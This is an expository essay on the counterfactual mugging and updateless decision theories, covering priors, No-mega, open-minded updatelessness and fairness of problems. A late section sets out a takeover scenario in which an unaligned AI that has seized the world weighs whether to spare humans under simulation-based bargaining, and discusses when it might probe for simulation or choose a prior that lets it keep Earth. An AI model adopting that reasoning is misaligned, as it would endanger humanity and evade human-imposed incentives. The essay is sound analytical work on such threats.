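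### How the predictor works

FDT's advice depends on how the predictor makes its forecasts. MacAskill imagines a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor does not run your decision function or anything like it, so FDT treats the forecast as only a correlation and recommends taking both boxes. He thinks this removes much of the reason for adopting FDT, because the intuition for taking one box doesn't depend on the predictor's method. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts the result and says that taking both boxes is right in that case.

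The mugging supports the defence here. If Omega rewarded all Scots and no one else when the coin landed heads, being willing to pay would earn you nothing, so you should refuse even if you judge by policies.

Still, it may be unclear whether a forecast depends on your function. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It is doing the same sums as ours if foreigners read the signs the opposite way, but different sums if they read them as we do. He concludes that no objective fact determines whether two machines run the same algorithm. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that the two calculators run different algorithms but both depend on the same function, whatever anyone takes the signs to mean. This helps with the calculators, but we still need a general explanation of when a physical process depends on a function.

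### When only another possible self gains

Abram Demski, who had proposed choosing policies by early market prices, distinguished two kinds of case in which you do better by not updating. In one, you gain in the situation you are actually in. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem you can think faster than the Predictor and could work out its forecast before you choose. If you would do that and then take both boxes whatever the forecast was, the Predictor will have expected it and left the opaque box empty. If you ignore what you could have worked out and take only the opaque box, you get the million.

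In the other kind of case, only your other possible selves gain. When Omega asks for your $100, the person who would have collected $10,000 is someone you could have been but no longer think you might be. Paying yields a gain only if you average over both results of the coin toss, including heads.

The table compares the mugging with other cases in which FDT recommends something costly. It assumes that the predictor never makes a mistake.

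| Case | What following the policy costs you at the time | What you have already gained | How often its followers face this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full transparent boxes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Always |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $1,000 | Your life | Always |
| Blackmail letter | $999,000 more than paying | Nothing | Never |
| Bomb | Your life, to save $100 | Nothing | Never |
| Counterfactual mugging | $100 | Nothing | Half the time |

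The mugging is the only case in the table where a follower regularly has to pay and gets nothing in return. In each of the others, the policy affects whether you face the choice. A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* used this to argue that the bomb scenario is hardly real, because someone who takes the left box would almost never face it. Another reader found this incoherent, since whatever is happening to you must be real. Either way, the argument doesn't apply to the mugging, because Omega asks for the money every time the coin lands tails, whether or not you are someone who pays.

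Most people would much rather lose $100 than burn to death, so the mugging seems less shocking than Bomb. But paying is harder to justify, because a defender of the policy cannot point to a benefit you have received or say that such cases almost never happen.

### "Why should you pay?"

In 2019 the LessWrong writer Chris Leong asked other readers this question. He was inclined to pay but thought the usual reasons for doing so were inadequate. Nobody denies that a refuser would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, so repeating this does not answer someone who thinks it irrelevant. He also thought that a commitment you would have made, but didn't, could not settle the matter without further argument. In Newcomb's problem, acting as though you were committed to taking one box shows that you were, and the million is there. In the mugging, once you see tails you would rather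 not have been committed, and you find that you weren't if you refuse.

Leong considered other answers. Yudkowsky had said that rational agents should win whatever procedure they have to follow, but after tails you can win simply by keeping your money. You might pay because you care about the person you would have been on heads, but it is easy to imagine someone who doesn't care. You might also pay in case your reasoning is wrong. That could be sensible if Omega really came, but it would not show whether paying is right.

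Demski answered that people have to judge a decision method before they use it. Someone reading about the mugging does not yet know how any future coin will fall, and from that position paying looks better on average. Demski argued that followers of CDT or EDT would choose UDT if they asked which method they currently expect to serve them best. If followers of EDT asked instead which method would look best in each later situation, they would choose EDT again. He thought this second test was circular, because a similar test could justify any theory.

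Leong accepted the argument for future muggings but asked about one that takes you by surprise. He objected that the average includes a branch you know you are not in, so you cannot use it to show that that branch should count. Demski replied that excluding the branch assumes that you should update, which was the point at issue. Both complaints seem fair. Before the toss, both measures of success favor being someone who pays, but after tails they give different answers, and each side argues from its own measure.

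Demski also conceded that a learning agent might reasonably refuse a few muggings before it came to accept them, and that only refusing forever would clearly be a mistake. Leong observed that if Omega comes only once, this sounds very much like saying that refusing is reasonable.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

A symmetric version of the mugging, now known as the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, did persuade Leong. He and another LessWrong reader came up with it independently. Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result, and asks for $100 whichever way it fell. It then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had the coin fallen the other way.

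| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |

As in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, you save $100 by refusing, whatever you would have done after the other result. But someone who always pays gets $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. The reader who proposed the game could not think of a case where someone who ignores his other possible self is certain to do better. Leong thought the game showed that updating fails even by its own standard, because the person who always pays ends up richer in the branch he is in.

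It is much less clear that this supports paying in the original mugging. In the symmetric game, the person who pays also receives a reward, so the game belongs with Demski's first kind of case. Always paying also beats never paying in both columns, so comparing them requires no probabilities. In Nesov's game, paying wins on heads and loses on tails. To prefer paying, you have to give heads some weight after seeing tails, and whether you should is the point in dispute.

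Another commenter said that ordinary correlation could explain why one should pay in the symmetric game. The person who sees heads and the person who would have seen tails reason in much the same way. If you pay, that is evidence that you would have paid after the other result too. Let r be the probability that you would have made the same choice in both cases. EDT then values the two acts as follows:

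V(pay) = 10,000r − 100

V(refuse) = 10,000(1 − r).

Paying is better if r is above 0.505. So a follower of EDT can pay in the symmetric game while still updating, and without caring about the other branch. In the original game, the same person refuses, because their answer after tails is no evidence that they will get any reward.

The reader who had proposed the game replied that the two selves see different results, so their choices need not be linked. You could, for example, decide to pay only on heads. This limits the correlation reply, but if you have no reason to treat heads differently from tails, you would probably do the same in both cases. CDT still recommends refusing, because it treats what you would have done after the other result as fixed. The game therefore counts against CDT, but someone can accept its lesson and still keep Omega's $100.

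The commenters who liked the argument thought it would be unprincipled to care about other branches only in games like this one. But a selfish person can follow an obvious principle, which is to pay when the kind of person who pays is richer in the branch he is actually in. By that principle, he should pay the driver in Parfit's story and pay in the symmetric game, but refuse in the original mugging.

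### Which problems are fair tests?

Every comparison of this kind depends on the choice of problems, because for any theory one can invent a problem that makes it look bad. *Functional Decision Theory* gives the example of a rule that picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The rule is poor, but it would do very well if a reliable predictor rewarded its followers and punished everyone else. A predictor could punish followers of FDT in the same way.

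Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the dilemma at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the Predictor rewards anyone who takes one box, whatever their reasons. A problem that rewarded people for following CDT would be unfair.

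Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their definition of a fair problem needs work. Suppose someone copies Fiona, who follows functional decision theory (FDT), and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but Fiona always receives it, while followers of other theories may escape. The problem seems unfair to Fiona, but Yudkowsky and Soares could not give a general method for turning it into a problem that is equally unfair to someone else.

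Schwarz objected that even the phrase "depends only on" is disputed. A causal theorist will say that in Newcomb's problem the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which you cannot control. If dependence means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. He concluded that there is no neutral definition of fairness on which FDT always does best.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived the objection in *Functional Decision Theory Not Even Wrong Also Wrong*. He pointed out that adopting FDT in the actual world may make you sad, because academic philosophers will think you silly, and he imagined a government that tortured everyone who believed in it. A reader replied that such problems count as unfair because one can imagine a world that punishes the followers of any theory. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* makes a similar appeal to symmetry and argues that critics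 would never scrutinize another decision method this closely. The replies succeed against the example of the torturing government, which punishes a belief, but they do not provide the missing definition of fairness for predictors who respond to what people would do.

It is hard to say whether the mugging is fair. Omega's reward doesn't depend on why you would pay, and in that respect Omega resembles Newcomb's Predictor. A predictor that instead gave $10,000 on heads to people who would refuse to pay on tails would be just as fair, and a follower of FDT who knew the rules would refuse to pay.

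But Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that a problem is unfair if it punishes an agent for rational behaviour in a different problem. On heads, Omega withholds $10,000 from people because they would have refused to pay on tails. The game is fair if the toss and both its results make up a single dilemma, and people who would pay then do better by $4,950 on average. If the dilemma begins when Omega asks for the money, the heads result belongs to a different problem, and people who refuse do better by $100.

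## Which starting beliefs to judge a policy by, 2009 to 2026

Someone who pays Omega judges the policy by the probabilities that held before the coin toss. With a fair coin, it doesn't matter how long before, because the probability of heads stays at one half until the toss. In July 2009 MBlume, the LessWrong reader who had proposed doing whatever your past self would have precommitted to, asked what to do when you held different probabilities at different times in the past.

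### Where the one half comes from

In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, MBlume replaced the coin with an urn that holds one marble, either red or blue. If it is blue, Omega asks you for 1,000 units of utility. If it is red, Omega gives you 1,000 units, provided you would have agreed to the request had it been blue. You have spent years investigating the colour, and your estimate has gone up and down. Without your knowledge, other people have been running a prediction market on the colour, in which the price of a bet on red serves as a probability. Omega shows you a graph of the prices over the past few years. The puzzle is which of these probabilities you should use to decide whether to give Omega the units.

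If r is the probability of red, a policy of paying is worth

1,000r − 1,000(1 − r) = 2,000r − 1,000,

so it is the better policy when r is above one half. Suppose you thought red was 70 percent likely when you were twenty and 40 percent likely when you were thirty, and the last market price before Omega looked was 55 percent. Paying is then worth 400 units by your first estimate, −200 by your second and 100 by the market's. Nesov's sums hide this difficulty. With $100 at stake against $10,000, paying is the better policy if heads had a prior of more than about 1 percent, so almost any opinion you ever held would give the same advice.

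One reader thought you should use all the information you have, as usual. Another disagreed, saying that the relevant probability is the probability that the marble is red given only that Omega set up the game. If you also take into account that Omega is now asking you to pay, that probability is zero. On this view, looking into the urn after Omega has told you the colour doesn't count. The same reader admitted that it is tricky to say which partial information does count, and compared this to the problem of hindsight bias in court, where a judge who knows that an accident happened has to decide how likely it should have seemed beforehand.

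The answer depends partly on how Omega makes its forecast. If the marble is red, Omega must predict what you would have done if it had been blue, which requires an assumption about the evidence you would have had. Suppose you started at 50 percent, and a test then moved you to either 70 or 30 percent. If Omega keeps the test result fixed and changes only the marble, you should pay only when the test favoured red. That policy is worth 200 units on average, so even your earlier self would want you to use the test.

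But Omega might also replace the test result with one that you could have got with a blue marble. Let q be the probability that you would pay if the marble were blue. You then collect the reward with probability q if the marble is red, and pay with probability q if it is blue, so your average gain is

0.5 × q × 1,000 − 0.5 × q × 1,000 = 0,

whatever you do with the test. Only the original 50 percent matters in this case. (Changing the result of your calculation had the same effect when the coin was a digit of pi.) So once you have a starting point and know Omega's method, you can work out how to treat later evidence. You still need the starting point.

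### No-mega

Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* had run into the same difficulty in a different way. A commenter called Caspian invented No-mega, a predictor as honest and accurate as Omega. Without asking you anything, No-mega predicts whether you would have paid Omega if you had never met No-mega. It gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid.

Caspian then imagined a magic box. When you open it, No-mega comes out with probability p, and otherwise Omega comes out and plays its usual game. Before you open it you may commit yourself to a policy. With Nesov's sums,

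E(pay) = (1 − p) × 4,950

E(refuse) = p × 10,000.

Paying is the better policy only when p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. A comment under the original post gives 9/29, about 0.31, because it assumes that Omega asks for a tenth of the prize, or $1,000. The threshold is well below one half mainly because No-mega hands out money every time, while Omega does so only on heads. If No-mega also tossed a coin and paid refusers only on heads, the threshold would be about 0.497.

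One reader decided not to commit to anything, since a predictor that rewards refusers ("No-mega") is as easy to imagine as one that rewards payers. Somebody replied that once you have met Omega, you know it exists, while No-mega is still only an idea. But this reply depends on updating on Omega's arrival, and a later commenter objected that followers of UDT aren't supposed to update. He asked why, if they may update on meeting Omega, they may not also update on the coin landing tails. He thought they had to use either a prior from before they knew which predictor they would meet, which seemed to him obviously out of date, or their present knowledge, by which paying just costs $100.

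A follower of UDT has to take the first option. Suppose his prior gives weight a to Omega's game and weight b to No-mega's. He pays if 4,950a exceeds 10,000b, and meeting Omega changes neither weight. Defenders of paying answered that b should hardly matter, because for every No-mega we can imagine a "Metanomega" that rewards payers instead, and the two cancel out. The commenter then realized he had wrongly assumed that his answer to Omega could matter only in worlds where Omega exists, when No-mega also acts on that answer. He still found the usual explanations of why UDT pays incomplete, because they leave out p.

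The cancellation is plausible, but it is an assumption about the prior, and UDT does not guarantee it. Nesov's puzzle avoids the problem by mentioning only one predictor, but an agent that chose its policy before seeing any evidence would have to weigh every predictor it could think of.

### How far back to go

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned this into a general worry in 2021. He was troubled that "do what you would have committed to" has no clear meaning until someone says what you are supposed to have known when you made the commitment. He did not think a theory was decisively refuted because it sometimes requires you to hand over money for nothing.

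You could try going back to beliefs you once held. For the mugging, these would be your beliefs from a time when you knew about Omega's offer but not how the coin had landed. In Nesov's story there is no such time, because you learn both at once. You never held the beliefs that make paying look good, and perhaps nobody ever did. Somebody has to construct them by deciding which of your present beliefs to delete.

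If you instead use the beliefs you held at a real earlier time, you may not like the policy they favor. A person who has left the religion he was raised in would have made very different commitments as a child, and he has no wish to keep them now. He might prefer to ask what a much wiser version of that child would have chosen. But a child that wise might know how the coin would land, so he would also have to specify what the child doesn't know.

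And there is no obvious place to stop. Before childhood comes a mind that has not yet learned which person it will be, or what kind of world it will live in. Before that comes a mind that has not yet learned arithmetic, and Carlsmith asked how likely such a mind should think it that two and two make five. (The designers of logical priors had met this problem when they tried to decide how early a stage of reasoning to use.)

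Even if everyone agreed on a standpoint, it might be impossible to work out which policy is best from there. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the best policy from the standpoint of just before the driver stops is to pay in town. From a few years earlier, it might be better to refuse the lift, because a younger self who foresaw this might stay out of the desert. From a standpoint that doesn't take logic for granted, you might have to consider sacrifices to gods whose existence is contradictory. Someone who always takes the highest payoff he can be sure of never has to think about such gods, but someone who sometimes gives up a sure gain for the sake of a policy needs another reason to ignore them.

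A LessWrong post from November 2023 distinguished four motivations for acting as UDT recommends, and the motive can affect the choice of prior. If you pay because you care about the person you would have been on heads, the prior's weights are how much you care about each branch, and nobody else can correct them. If you pay because you would have promised to, the relevant probabilities are the ones you would have had when you made the promise. If you pay because you may be part of Omega's forecast, you don't need an earlier standpoint, because your present beliefs already include that possibility.

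### Dai's list of puzzles

By 2023 Wei Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggested that MIRI was mistaken to present FDT, its variant of UDT, as a clear advance. He thought academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of thought uncovers a set of new problems. He listed seven that he had worked on, or hoped others would solve, before he mostly gave up decision theory for metaphilosophy. As far as he knew, none had a definitive solution.

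Several of them concern the starting point, including one about anthropic reasoning, or what you can infer from the fact that you exist and observe what you do. Philosophers have rival rules for this, which under UDT become different preferences about which observers to benefit. That seems to avoid the dispute, but Dai asked whether it is right and where the preferences come from.

Another concerns a population in which most agents follow UDT or TDT and a few follow CDT. They meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma once, and nobody can tell which theory the other player follows. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If one agent in ten follows CDT, the UDT agents cooperate and average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while the CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The UDT agents have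 still chosen their best policy, since they would get only 1 each if they all defected. This holds as long as fewer than half the population follows CDT, so they need an estimate of that share before they play. But the CDT agents' higher average is awkward for a theory whose supporters recommend it by saying that its followers get more of what they want.

The first problem on Dai's list was "indexical" values, which refer to the person who holds them, as when you want money for yourself and not just for somebody like you. Before the toss, a selfish person wants to look after both of the people he might turn out to be, but afterwards he wants to look after only the one he is. UDT avoids this conflict only by assuming that agents have no indexical values, and Dai observed that humans seem to have them.

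Dai returned to the point in a 2024 discussion with a commenter who cared only about the real world and rejected UDT. Dai said that if you are sure there is only one real world, your later self is strictly better informed about which one it is, so it is puzzling that your earlier self would ever want to overrule your later self. The commenter answered that the two selves have different incentives, just as Parfit's hitchhiker has different incentives in the desert and in town.

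That answer works for the hitchhiker because the driver in the real world responds to what the traveller will do, but it works less well for the mugging. Your earlier self would not have wanted you to pay if he had known the coin would land tails. He wanted to bind you only because he didn't know how it would land, so now that you do know, a person who cares only about the real world has little reason to do as he wished.

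### Possibilities you had not thought of

A person who resolved to pay Omega in 2009 may never have considered a predictor like No-mega, in which case his prior gave it no probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* is about agents in this position. The practical concern behind it was that early AI systems might rush to commit themselves before their rivals did, when they had thought of very few of the relevant possibilities.

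They propose that an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility should write a new prior that includes it, then follow whichever policy would have been best by that prior. Suppose Alice plans to pay Omega and then hears about No-mega. She decides that she should have put the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega at 40 percent. That is above 33 percent, so she drops her plan. If she learns only that the coin landed tails, she changes nothing, because she had already considered tails. Revising a prior differs from updating, which redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already had in mind.

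In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a defender of the proposal said that an open-minded agent can either keep judging its commitment as its less aware self would or judge it by the prior it should have had. The two methods sometimes give different answers, and the defender preferred the second. Another commenter pointed out that a consistent agent can't expect future evidence to move its probabilities in any particular direction. The reply was that open-minded agents need not violate the version of this principle that applies to agents whose awareness can grow.

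Not updating is attractive partly because it makes an agent hard to exploit. The proposal weakens this protection, because an opponent can choose which possibilities to point out. Take the coin-tossing threateners, who demand $100 and threaten $10,000 in damage. Bob refuses all threats, because it has never occurred to him that anyone would threaten people without first checking whether they would comply. A threatener tells him that such people exist, and Bob revises his prior to give them a share of 2 percent. Complying is the better policy above 1 percent, so he now complies, and a threatener who can foresee this has a reason to approach him. If Bob ignored the news, he would be safe from this trick, but he would do badly if the news were true. The Center's researchers show that when awareness can grow, no agent can in general both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and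 be safe from exploitation. They define two open-minded extensions of updatelessness.

It is also hard to say what prior someone should have had. Alice has to decide how much weight she would have given No-mega before she knew how the coin would land. She now knows the result, and she will save $100 if the weight she settles on is high enough. Bayes's theorem determines how to update on evidence, but no comparable rule exists for new possibilities.

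Abram Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* starts with a repeated mugging. You pay Omega $100 on tails, and a week later it returns with the same offer, based on the same toss. Your prior probability of heads is still one half, so under UDT you pay every time Omega comes back. After a year of weekly visits you have paid $5,200 and know that no reward will ever arrive, although the policy's expected value under the prior is 52 × $4,950 = $257,400.

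As a policy choice, this is one mugging with stakes 52 times as large, so anyone who accepts the argument for paying once should accept it here. But the heads branch may seem less real each week. Most agents we would call intelligent learn from experience, and one that still gave even odds to a year-old coin toss would seem to have stopped learning. Open-mindedness alone doesn't excuse it from paying, since it had already considered every possibility that comes up during the year.

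Martín Soto argued in 2024 that such conflicts limit what updatelessness can do. He agreed that an agent that wants to do as well as possible by its prior should not update. But he thought an agent that fixes its policy early may do worse on average in a complicated world, because it can't use later observations to correct a bad prior. He also saw no reason to expect two powerful agents to start from the same prior, so each may commit itself to demands that the other rejects under its own prior. One commenter disagreed, arguing that agents get stuck or race to commit themselves because they reason badly about information, and that not updating is the general cure. That may hold for two agents that share a prior, but it doesn't help two that begin with different ideas of what is fair.

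More recently, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when an agent would choose to keep its own way of making decisions. The paper uses the term "tiling" for the persistence of an agent's properties over time. Earlier attempts used agents that had to prove their actions met some standard, and Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, was an obstacle. The paper instead uses agents that maximise expected utility, and sketches basic results for several versions of UDT. Such results could show that an agent would keep its prior and its policy, but this would not show that the prior was good to begin with.

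### Paying an AI to spare the losers

David Matolcsi makes a serious proposal that raises these questions in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He suggests that if humanity builds a superintelligence that does what people want, and settles a large part of the universe, our descendants should simulate many civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. In some of the simulations, an AI whose aims differ from people's will take over. If it promptly alters itself so that it will leave the humans on Earth alone for at least a billion years, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms the humans, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it can expect at most a server to run on.

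An AI that really has taken over the world can't tell that it is not in one of these simulations. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible, and let s be its probability of being simulated. Sparing Earth gains ten planets if it is simulated and costs one if it is not, so it should spare Earth if

10s − (1 − s) > 0,

which means that s must be above 1/11, or about 9 percent. Rolf Nelson had suggested something similar on a mailing list in 2007.

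The bargain is a counterfactual mugging with humanity as Omega. The AI has won in its own branch, and we ask it for one planet there. We reward it in a branch where we won, but only if it is the kind of AI that would have given up the planet. The simulations give even an AI that updates an ordinary reason to agree. Several commenters thought the simulations were an unnecessary complication, since an AI that judged by policies would count the reward without them. Matolcsi replied that the first AI to take over might not judge by policies.

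The humans who survive have to keep to a policy as well. Once they know they have won, giving up the ten planets gains them nothing. Matolcsi wanted to commit himself now because he feared that in a million years, with his friends safe, he would find the trade a waste. Dai answered that nothing we do today can bind those people, and compared such a commitment to a child ordering his adult self to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour a solemn promise to spend one part in a hundred million of his money on action figures. Dai doubted that the fraction would seem so small to people who could use every planet for something they valued.

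Nate Soares, who had argued in an earlier post that decision theory won't save us from a hostile AI, objected to the probabilities. Leave out the simulations, and let w be the weight the AI gives to branches where humans won and are willing to pay. If they offer R planets for each one it gives up, it should agree when

w × R > 1 − w.

If w is 20 percent, any offer above four planets is enough. But Soares pointed out that you can think humanity has a 20 percent chance of surviving without thinking that it survives in 20 percent of the quantum branches that start from today. You may not know whether the task is within our abilities, and if it is not, we fail in nearly all the branches. If success took 75 even-odds quantum coincidences, w would be 1 in 2⁷⁵ and R would have to be about 4 × 10²², so the survivors could hardly buy a single star for the losers with everything they owned.

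Matolcsi asked why one should count from today rather than from 200 years ago, which would include many more human histories, some with wiser people in charge. Soares replied that branches that separated from ours long ago include more survivors, but those survivors have an enormous number of failed civilisations to rescue and no special reason to pick ours. Branches that separated recently, he said, contain people who would want to save us in particular, but if we fail, nearly all of them fail too.

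They also argued about how much chance could still affect the outcome. One commenter supposed that Soares's existence lowers the risk by only 1 in 10 billion. Whether he or somebody else was born depended on tiny physical events a few decades ago, so the commenter reasoned that such events could change the risk by about that much, which is vastly more than 1 in 2⁷⁵. Soares accepted that chance has more influence over decades, and thought his claim was much more likely to hold over a few years.

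The difference affects how much the survivors could compensate the AI for. If they held 1 branch in 10 billion, they could compensate it for losing at most about 1 part in 10 billion of its own universe. One planet is far less than that. But sparing humanity might also delay the AI's expansion, and by Toby Ord's estimate, which Matolcsi cites, a one-year delay puts about 1 part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies permanently out of reach. On these figures, the survivors could compensate the AI for the planet but not for a year's delay.

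Much of this dispute is about whether to treat our prospects as a coin flip, which can land differently in different quantum branches, or as a digit of pi, which is the same in all of them. If alignment (getting an AI to do what people want) is too hard for a civilisation like ours, that is largely a fact about computer science and holds in every branch. An AI that has won and understood why may therefore give almost no weight to a human victory. To keep giving us a 20 percent chance, it would need to use a logical prior from before it had worked this out. We would like it to use that prior, since it makes our offer valuable, but an AI that wanted to keep Earth could just as reasonably choose a later prior.

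*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (April 2025) describes a variant meant to keep the AI from ever being sure. Our descendants would simulate powerful beings, edit their thoughts so that false mathematics seemed true to them, and reward those who were kind to the weak. An AI that seemed to have proved that humans always lose would then have to consider that someone might have tampered with the proof. Matolcsi thought this might work but doubted that the AI could tell what such simulators wanted, since an AI that can't trust logic has no reason to think they care about humans rather than, say, about leaving rocks unbroken.

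Matolcsi suggested that the parties should instead begin with a prior that everyone would find natural. Thomas Schelling had described how people who can't communicate may still coordinate on an option that stands out, now called a Schelling point. Matolcsi's example was the day ChatGPT came out. The winners, human or AI, in all the branches that have separated since then would first make a deal with each other. Their coalition would then bargain with the winners from branches that split off earlier, and eventually perhaps with beings whose existence is logically impossible. He expected each step to be harder than the last, because agreeing on a natural distribution and guessing what the others valued would get harder. This proposal gives the bargaining a definite starting point, but an AI that would have had a better position from some other date has no obvious reason to accept it.

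No-mega has a counterpart here too. A commenter pointed out that an AI that had conquered the universe could run its own simulations and reward young AIs in them for pursuing their goals without regard to us. If it was much more likely to win than we were, it would have far more resources to offer. Matolcsi answered that some people would give up many planets to save Earth, whereas an AI that valued all planets equally would never give up more than one to have Earth destroyed. So we might offer more than the conquering AI would, although the young AI would still have to estimate how many simulators of each kind there are.

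### How people and models answer

Matolcsi thought that the first AI to take over might follow something like CDT, which he considered very common among people. Another commenter disagreed, citing the way people respond to threats. There is little evidence to settle this for the mugging. Surveys of philosophers have asked about Newcomb's problem, and in 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems for testing language models. But as of October 2026 there appear to be no published figures on how often people or language models would give Omega the $100. Scott Alexander's remark that most people who hear the problem aren't tempted to pay is an impression, and the LessWrong readers who argued for paying were self-selected.
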